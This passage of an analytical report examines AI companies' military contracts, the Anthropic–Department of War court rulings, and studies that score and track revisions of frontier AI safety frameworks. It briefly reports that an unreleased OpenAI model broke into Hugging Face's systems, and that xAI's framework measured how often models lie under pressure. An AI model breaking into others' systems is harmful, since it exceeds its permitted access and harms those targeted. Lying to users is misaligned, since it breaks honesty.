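| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to or otherwise subvert a system | "Manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, with no bad motive needed |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
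| Present position | Set aside | In force |

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" helps explain how Anthropic could both win and lose over the same conduct. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" had a narrower meaning because it appears beside words such as "sabotage", and she did not think it covered a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

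The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. The appeals court found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The judges disagreed even though they had emails, sworn statements and the officials' own posts, which is far more evidence than readers of a published principle usually have.

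Which court was right matters in practice to other suppliers. If the government was punishing speech, a company might safely keep a limit by negotiating in private, but if the refusal alone was enough to prompt the government's action, any limit stricter than the law requires carries a risk. The government's lawyers argued that the department would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly.

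For now, the US Department of War can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was listed as ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

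### OpenAI's agreement with the department

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and published excerpts the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines without qualification, but the contract wording on the same page is more conditional.

| Red line as OpenAI states it | Contract wording | What the contract may still allow |
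|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Surveillance that the department did not intend |
| No directing autonomous weapons | No use to "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Directing them where no rule requires human control |
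| No high-stakes automated decisions | No high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under the same rules | Decisions for which no rule requires approval |

The contract also allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics asked why the department would accept from OpenAI what it had just refused Anthropic. The department may have agreed because the weapons clause mostly repeats limits that already bound it, so it gave up little. A flat prohibition would have ruled out something the law allowed.

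OpenAI added the surveillance wording on 2 March, after the first version was public. It covers personal data that the government buys, which was Amodei's main example. It is also broader than Anthropic's limit in one respect, since it prohibits deliberately tracking a single American as well as mass surveillance.

However, the new wording depends on intent. Suppose a military agency buys location records for everyone in a city to find one foreign spy, and an AI model builds profiles of 50,000 residents in the process. A flat ban on mass surveillance of Americans would very probably cover this. Under OpenAI's wording, the agency could reply that it was looking for a foreigner and profiled the residents only as a by-product. Anthropic had warned of this problem, saying that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

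Mentioning intent is reasonable because an analyst who translates an intercepted foreign message may find an American's name in it, and a contract that made this a breach would be unworkable. The contract could deal with such accidents more narrowly by requiring the agency to delete the information and report how much it had collected. An outsider could check compliance with this requirement more easily than an official's intent, especially in a classified programme.

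A promise tied to law also changes when the law does. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot loosen it. The published excerpts only partly support this. They give a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but the clause about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. The department could argue that this means its policy at the time of use. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) took up this question within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* Even if a contract did hold the law to its current form, any gaps in that law would remain.

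Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on supplying its models only through the cloud, running its own safety software and involving security-cleared staff. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. These controls could stop a use that the contract permits. Anthropic had firmer terms but no way to see whether the department followed them. However, outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's controls, and a model in the cloud could still help choose targets for a weapon elsewhere.

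### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The policy behind OpenAI's weapons clause is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, though officials often describe it as keeping people responsible for lethal decisions.

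Requiring "judgment" is weaker than requiring "control". A commander might send drones into an area for an hour and let their software choose which vehicles to strike. The commander would have used judgment about the place, time and type of weapon, but would not have chosen any of the targets. The directive could allow this if the department considered that level of judgment appropriate. In 2018 the American government told a United Nations meeting that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that manual control is not always necessary.

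Flexible wording has a practical justification here. Warships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles because nobody could approve each shot in time. A rule requiring a person to confirm every target would either prohibit these defences or need a long list of exceptions. The directive also backs its loose phrase with procedures, including realistic testing and, for many new autonomous weapons, review by senior officials before development and again before use. But those officials belong to the department, and its deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

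OpenAI's contract prohibits directing autonomous weapons only where a rule requires "human control", but the department's directive uses the word "judgment". The department could argue that its directive never requires control, in which case that part of the clause would exclude very little. OpenAI could answer that courts prefer to read a contract so that every clause has some effect. The clause would have avoided this possible dispute if it had referred to human judgment or simply prohibited the use.

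These texts also differ in who can loosen them without anyone else's agreement:

| Text | What the limit depends on | Who can loosen it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2018 item on weapons | A technology's principal purpose | Google, which deleted it in 2025 |
| Anthropic's two limits | The meaning of "mass" and "autonomous" | Neither party, though the department can stop buying |
| "Any lawful use" | Whatever the law allows at the time | Congress, or the department where its own rules set the limit |
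| OpenAI's clause on weapons | Where a rule requires human control | The same, unless the contract fixes the rules as they stood in 2026 |
| Directive 3000.09 | What the department considers appropriate | The department |

### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is that the president and Congress should decide how the country fights because they answer to voters, and the head of an AI company does not. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On this view, "any lawful use" is the right standard because elected legislators decide what is lawful.

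Whoever wins an election, an army also has a practical need to know that its equipment will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on (Thayer, 2026). Michael was concerned partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. He wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software.

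The evidence for that fear is mixed. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the department has it. The record did not show what the executive's question was about, and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to that use. The appeals court considered future versions instead. Anthropic shapes each new model through training, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department tests every new model before using it, but a test may miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

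Anthropic's offer of exceptions may have made the worry worse. According to Michael, the company's leaders said in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. This was more flexible than a flat prohibition, but it would have given a private company a say during an operation. A fixed exclusion avoids this, because the army knows before it signs which uses are excluded and can buy another product for them.

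The government's ability to buy elsewhere is also the strongest answer to the democratic argument, because a company that declines to sell its product for one use does not stop the government from pursuing that use another way. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, Amodei offered to help the department switch to another one, and Lin noted that the department was free to choose. The answer would be weaker if every leading developer imposed the same limit, or if only one had a model good enough for the job, since a few executives could then effectively set military policy.

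Another reply is that a practice can be lawful without voters having approved it. Congress has never voted to let agencies use AI to assemble files on millions of Americans from purchased data. The practice may be legal mainly because legislators wrote the relevant laws before it was possible. Some of the limits on weapons are the department's own policy, so a contract that defers to them lets the customer set its own limits. A supplier may also know more than the buyer about how its product fails, much as an aircraft manufacturer knows the speed at which a wing breaks. This argument supports Anthropic's limit on weapons better than its limit on surveillance, which rested mostly on values.

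One can accept the government's whole argument about who should decide and still object to the penalty. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, took roughly this position. It agreed that Claude raised some reliability concerns but found serious legal problems with the designation. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not receive the designation. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk becoming an official threat to national security. Anthropic made a similar point in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

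Congress could settle much of the disagreement by prohibiting particular uses. If it banned agencies from buying Americans' location records without a warrant, every AI company's "any lawful use" contract would immediately exclude the practice. Elected legislators would have set the limit, as the government says they should, and no company would have to risk its business to defend it.

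## How firmly company safety frameworks bind their authors

Anthropic lost a large customer because it kept its two limits on military use. A safety framework, by contrast, mostly limits the company's own conduct, and nobody else has to agree to the wording. Most of today's frameworks stem from promises AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Researchers have since tried to measure how much the frameworks require.

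### The promise at Seoul

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "undertake" to develop and deploy their most advanced models responsibly and to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

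Each company has to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In the firmest sentence, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. "Commit" expresses the strongest level of obligation, and the sentence makes no exception for cost or competition.

How much the sentence requires depends on thresholds that each company defines for itself. They mark the point at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", but the text does not specify who makes that judgment. Companies should get advice from "trusted actors", including their own governments "as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the document. In one place it lets a company decide whether to assess a model's risks before and during training as well as before release.

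The companies accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." An outsider can judge a framework by this standard without relying on any other idea of good practice.

Stelling and colleagues found frameworks from twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Magic and Nvidia were not among the first 16 signatories. Another six companies had made the promise but published no framework by the time of the study: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. A third of these 18 companies had therefore not kept the one part of the promise that anyone could check on a website. Neither list includes IBM or Samsung, both original signatories.

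Most frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the company takes a certain step, such as adding safeguards or tightening security. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed a threshold.

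### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that favours stricter risk management by AI companies. In a study first posted in December 2025, they compared the twelve frameworks with an ideal derived from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They broke the ideal into 65 criteria and scored every company on each one. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process.

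A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one. Fuller treatments score higher, up to 100%. Firmness also counts, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

One criterion is whether a company has defined its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it is willing to accept, for each kind of risk. A description in words is enough. Meta scored 75% because it listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI gave exact numbers of deaths and dollars for misuse, but it scored only 50% because it set no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind, which left "severe harm" undefined, scored 10%.

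A stricter criterion is whether a company states a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability, such as a chance below 1% a year of more than $500 million in damage. No company scored above 10% on it. OpenAI, for example, puts numbers on severe harm but does not say what probability of it would be acceptable.

The table shows the results for each group of criteria. The last row combines the best score that any company earned on each criterion.

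| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
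| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best existing commitments combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

Some scores are low because a framework omits a subject, and others because its wording is loose. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. On the criterion for a clear policy of stopping work when safeguards fall short, four companies shared the top score of 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

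A commitment that says "will" can still depend on the company's discretion. OpenAI writes that it "will work with third parties to evaluate safeguards", but only if it decides that a release warrants such testing and if high-quality testing is available. OpenAI could therefore go years without inviting an outside tester and not break this commitment. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25% for outside checks on its safeguards against misuse, which was the joint highest score.

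All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, so even a company that invites testers in has not promised to let them publish their findings. In their joint paper on the EU Code of Practice, several model providers had asked for the power to prevent such publication.

### What the 54% figure shows

The 54% in the last row is the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 90% on audits and 10% on testing, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 50%, but a third company that copied the first's audit commitments and the second's testing commitments would average 90%.

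Every point in the 54% comes from a commitment an AI company has already published, so at least one company considered each of them practical enough to publish. This matters because companies often object that stricter commitments are impractical. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, commits to yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. Naver, a South Korean company, promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Anthropic committed not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

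The argument has gaps. No company has made all of these promises at once, and a company that could accept each one separately might find them too burdensome together. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers, and a company whose models are far from any dangerous threshold gives up little by promising to act when they reach it. The scores reward detail as well as firmness, so the 54% does not mean companies have already accepted "must" in place of "may" on half of the subjects.

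The objection about practicality is weakest for governance, where the median score is 20% and the best existing commitments would score 75%. AI companies can appoint risk officers and internal auditors, as older industries do, without new science. The objection is much stronger for risk analysis, where even the best commitments would score only 39%. Nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate the probability that a new model will help someone cause a disaster.

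### Who can override OpenAI's safety advice

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method, affordance theory, to examine a single framework. Affordance theory began in psychology as a way to study what objects allow people to do and has since spread to design and policy.

The theory classifies objects by how strongly they influence what people do. A car that chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt *requests* the action, because the driver can ignore the noise. A car that will not start until the belt is fastened *demands* it. A car with no alarm merely *allows* it. An object can also *encourage*, *discourage* or *refuse* an action. People can get around all of these except a demand or a refusal.

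Coggins and colleagues applied the scale to three parties at OpenAI: the chief executive, the internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the board's Safety and Security Committee. One provision says that the company's leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Coggins and colleagues asked what each party could do under the provision. They rated it as allowing the chief executive to bypass the group. The group cannot stop a decision by withholding its advice, so the same provision denies it the power to block.

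| Provision in OpenAI's framework | Party | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory group reviews test results and recommends safeguards | Advisory group | Requests recommendations |
| Leadership can approve or reject the recommendations | Chief executive | Allows rejection |
| Leadership can decide without the group | Advisory group | Refuses a power to block |
| The board "may reverse a decision" where necessary | Board committee | Requests intervention |
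| The framework no longer uses the risk levels "low" and "medium" | Chief executive | Encourages release at the "medium" level |

They also compared the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled by MIT researchers. They concluded that it requests some evaluation of three risks and some research on another three, but requires evaluation of none. For the other 18, which include discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy, it merely allows OpenAI to run evaluations.

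This last finding is less informative than it sounds. Coggins and colleagues base it partly on the framework being materially "nothing more than a PDF file". By that reasoning, no document can demand anything, not even a statute, which is only text until a court enforces it. Nor could a PDF file refuse anything, yet they found that the framework refuses the advisory group a veto. Their tables also leave out some of the framework's firmest wording, including the rule that systems with High capability "must have safeguards" before deployment. The obligation ladder would put that rule at the top. The affordance scale is also useful, but it measures whether anyone can get around the rule.

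The finding about "medium" risks is also doubtful. OpenAI said it dropped the labels because they played no part in how it applied the framework. It is hard to see how removing a label encourages a release, though it might allow one. Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI had released its o1 model after rating it "medium" for biological and chemical risks. But OpenAI held that its models at that time could not yet pose severe risks in such areas, even without safeguards.

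The finding about the chief executive's power is much stronger because the framework grants that power explicitly. Dangerous models "must" have safeguards, but the chief executive can decide whether the safeguards are good enough, either against the advisory group's recommendation or without hearing from it. Only the board can reverse that decision. Coggins and colleagues doubt that the board is independent enough, partly because they believed that the chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to lead its safety committee, though he had left it in September 2024. They also doubt it because the board tried and failed to remove him in 2023.

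As in most companies, OpenAI's chief executive makes the major decisions and answers to the board, which makes it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. An advisory group with a veto could also delay an urgent fix, and the framework's comment that the group cannot "filibuster" suggests that its drafters were concerned about delay. But the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and competitive position, and high-risk industries often separate the people who assess a danger from those who profit from accepting it.

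Stelling and colleagues scored the same arrangement much more generously. They gave OpenAI 90% each for having an advisory committee and for board oversight, but only 50% for the ability of people inside the company to challenge management. They gave credit mostly for setting up such bodies and describing what they do, whereas the affordance analysis assessed what those bodies can prevent. The two results are compatible because OpenAI has described its safety institutions in more detail than most companies but has given only the board the power to overrule its chief executive.

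### How far to trust the scores

Whether a treatment is "partial" (25%) or "moderate" (50%) is a matter of judgment. Stelling and colleagues had several people review the scores and discussed them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but it does not show whether a separate team would have reached the same ones. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company or a sceptical reader can dispute any of them.

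The ranking also depends on how much each subject counts. Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of its governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total. Without governance, OpenAI would average about 33% and Anthropic about 29%, and Google DeepMind would overtake G42. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, though no plausible weighting would bring Cohere near the top.

The choice of benchmark has a larger effect. Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, often by studying accidents, and their engineers can test the same component thousands of times. AI developers have no comparable record for dangers that have not yet occurred. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. Nobody has shown that an AI company could reach 100% today, so a score of 34% does not amount to failure.

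The scorers also had a stake in the benchmark, because three of the study's six authors, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, had helped write the risk management proposal that supplied the criteria. An organisation that wants stricter rules has a reason to choose a demanding standard. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third, and disclosed this in the study. G42 scored highest on several criteria, including external audits, so SaferAI may have helped write some of the commitments behind the 54%.

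The companies agreed at Seoul that people should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and their frameworks do poorly by that standard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compared the main developers' thresholds for cyber-attacks, biological risks and automated AI research, and found that they are often "incomparable or unauditable". If a threshold is unauditable, people cannot assess whether a model has crossed it. A company can therefore claim to have made much the same safety commitments as its competitors while justifying a faster release.

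A more basic limit is that the scores measure what companies publish, which may not match what they do. A company with careful engineers may publish very little because its lawyers are cautious, and a company that publishes excellent promises may ignore them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's capabilities and risks, although xAI's framework had committed the company to sharing evaluation results.

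Ratings that cover more than the frameworks can rank companies very differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' research and other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues gave them 20% and 21%. Meta did better in their study because its framework contained more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models. Those commitments help anyone who wants to hold Meta to its word, but they do not show that Meta's models are as safe as Google's.

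### After the scores

Several of the scored texts are no longer current. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version in the study with one that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so its 34% score describes a policy it no longer follows. Google DeepMind has also issued a newer version. Stelling et al. and Zhu both found that revisions like these can change a commitment a great deal. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework too, after events tested the 2025 version.

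OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber-attacks. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training in response to both developments, and said the largest planned training run was still on hold.

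On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was the first to reach the Critical level. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and now judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

These delays are evidence that a framework with a low score can still have an effect. OpenAI repeatedly cited the framework's Critical level when explaining its actions, and it reported that the security work had been costly. The break-in at Hugging Face might have led to a pause anyway, so the framework's contribution is uncertain. OpenAI also decided for itself whether Astra was Critical, which work to stop and when the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders could not have predicted from the published framework how long the pause would last.

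OpenAI's 2025 framework said of the Critical level that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the 2025 definition. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had only said what it expected to do. If the framework had said "will" instead of "expect to", outsiders could have insisted on seeing the new rules first.

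## How commitments change when companies revise them

When OpenAI publishes its rewritten framework, most readers will rely on the company's own summary to learn which promises have changed, rather than compare the old and new texts line by line. To find out how much such summaries leave out, Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' safety frameworks and traced their commitments from one version to the next.

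### Measuring silent changes

The September 2026 collection contains 43 framework files, nine of which replaced an earlier file without a new version number. Most of the replacements fixed minor errors such as a misspelt surname, but Meta used one to narrow its framework. The original covered models that would "match or" exceed the most capable existing ones. The replacement, from early 2025, covered only models that would exceed them, and Meta still labelled it version 1.1.

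Seven companies had published more than one numbered version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including those that appeared only in the later version. Zhu counted only material changes, such as a narrower scope or a weaker verb, and ignored rewording that left a commitment equally strong.

Zhu then checked each company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Would someone who had read nothing else know about the change? There were three possible answers:

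| Answer | Example of a change | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with permission to deploy them once safeguards had reduced the risk | The measure had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partly announced | Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promised to do so at least every twelve | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
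| Silent | OpenAI replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with an optional clause on outside testing | Nothing |

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that a company's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

> Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
>
> Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

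Microsoft's line about its "update cadence" counts against the company on the strict reading, because readers would not learn from it that the discussions could now be half as frequent. On the lenient reading, Microsoft gets credit for pointing to the right part of the document.

OpenAI made 42 material changes in its 2025 revision. It announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. Its strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is therefore (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 57%. Its lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%.

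| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved to another document | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
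| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |
| All twelve | 230 | 77 | 173 | 64% | 30% |

Companies published accounts of eight revisions, and those accounts left out 64% of the material changes on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one. These figures exclude xAI, the company that told readers the least, because it published no account of any of its four revisions.

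When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened or removed it 75% of the time. If the 173 commitments they added are also counted, weakening made up slightly less than half of all material changes. The additions don't necessarily offset the losses, since a new promise to publish a report, for example, may not make up for a lost promise to stop.

Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

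### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human who coded the texts. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding, repeated it three times and recoded the disputed cases without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. Models from one family may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people working separately. The models were also coding the policies of the company that built them.

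Zhu settled the disagreements alone, after writing the coding rules and forming the hypothesis. The corrections mostly favoured the companies, by moving changes from "silent" to "partly announced", which gives some reassurance against bias. But they were large, and one late round of checks cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that companies do not fully announce most changes is therefore much more stable than any estimate of how many they omit altogether.

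The contrast between weakened and strengthened commitments is less secure. It almost disappears on the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. The result depends on where the coders drew the line between announced and partly announced, which is where they disagreed most. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the two additional models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's final answers, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

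The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. If Zhu counts whole sections, and treats a section as announced when the company announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. There is no comparable figure for other documents that companies revise, such as privacy policies, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually bad at announcing changes.

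### xAI and Google DeepMind lose firm wording

In the draft framework it published in February 2025, xAI said it "would" temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. The August version changed "would", a definite commitment in this context, to "may", which made the shutdown optional. It also weakened a promise to have outsiders test the company's safeguards.

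xAI's December 2025 framework required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The standard was undemanding, since a model could pass while lying almost half the time, but anyone who ran the test could check whether a model met it. In a June 2026 revision, xAI removed this threshold and adopted acceptance criteria for each risk, "incorporating a margin of security", but gave no figure. xAI did not publish reasons for either change.

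Google DeepMind loosened a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Under the September version, a model reaches it if it "has been used" in this way and progress has accelerated substantially "from historical rates".

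Zhu highlights the removal of "2x", the only figure for how much acceleration would meet the threshold. But it was an example, and Zhu's own rules usually treat examples as immaterial. The removal of "can" may matter more. The old wording could cover a model that was able to double the pace of research but had not yet done so. Read literally, the new wording applies only after the acceleration has happened, when it may be too late to prepare.

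Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions, which is an odd description of a threshold that lost its number and its dates. The company may have dropped the figure because it thought nobody could measure a doubling reliably, which would be a fair reason. In contrast, its next revision, in April 2026, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI was open about its most controversial change. Its first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version added an exception under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

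OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. Critics of the change included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. According to The Decoder, the change came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Both developments are consistent with competitive pressure on OpenAI, although a faster review is not necessarily laxer.

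The competitor clause appears as item 11 in OpenAI's list of changes. The list leaves out a new footnote under which modified versions of less dangerous models will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This looks more like an incomplete list than concealment, because the competitor clause was the obvious change to hide if OpenAI had wanted to hide unpopular ones.

### "Safely" and OpenAI's mission

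In early 2026, news reports said that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission. The evidence was in its Form 990, the public tax return on which American non-profits describe their mission each year. In its return for 2023, OpenAI said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, it said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

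The reports were right about the filings, but OpenAI had used the shorter sentence in its charter since 2018. It also opened the April 2025 framework with that sentence, followed by a commitment to "safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems". The tax return now matches the mission that OpenAI had long published elsewhere, so the missing adverb is weak evidence of a change in its attitude to safety.

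The other deletion, of the words about financial return, may matter more. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm so that investors could hold ordinary shares in it, and repeating those words would then have been awkward.

### Anthropic removes its pause commitment

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy drew more criticism than any of these. The policy had been the first safety framework, and its best-known promise was to stop if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic had already loosened that promise once, in October 2024.

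| Version | If safeguards fall behind | If competitors are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to February 2026 | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels"; pause training of a sufficiently capable model until security is adequate | Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones |
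| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic will delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe |

Zhu counts the 2024 change as silent. In its changelog, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. This wording was defensible because a narrower pause remained, but readers would not have learned from it that temporary measures could now replace a pause in some cases.

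The two promises to delay in version 3.0 leave a large gap. If Anthropic has a very capable model and one careless rival is close behind, neither promise applies, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. This is the situation that worries Anthropic most. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic accepts that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in. When the evidence is unclear, the policy does not require a delay.

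### Anthropic's reasons

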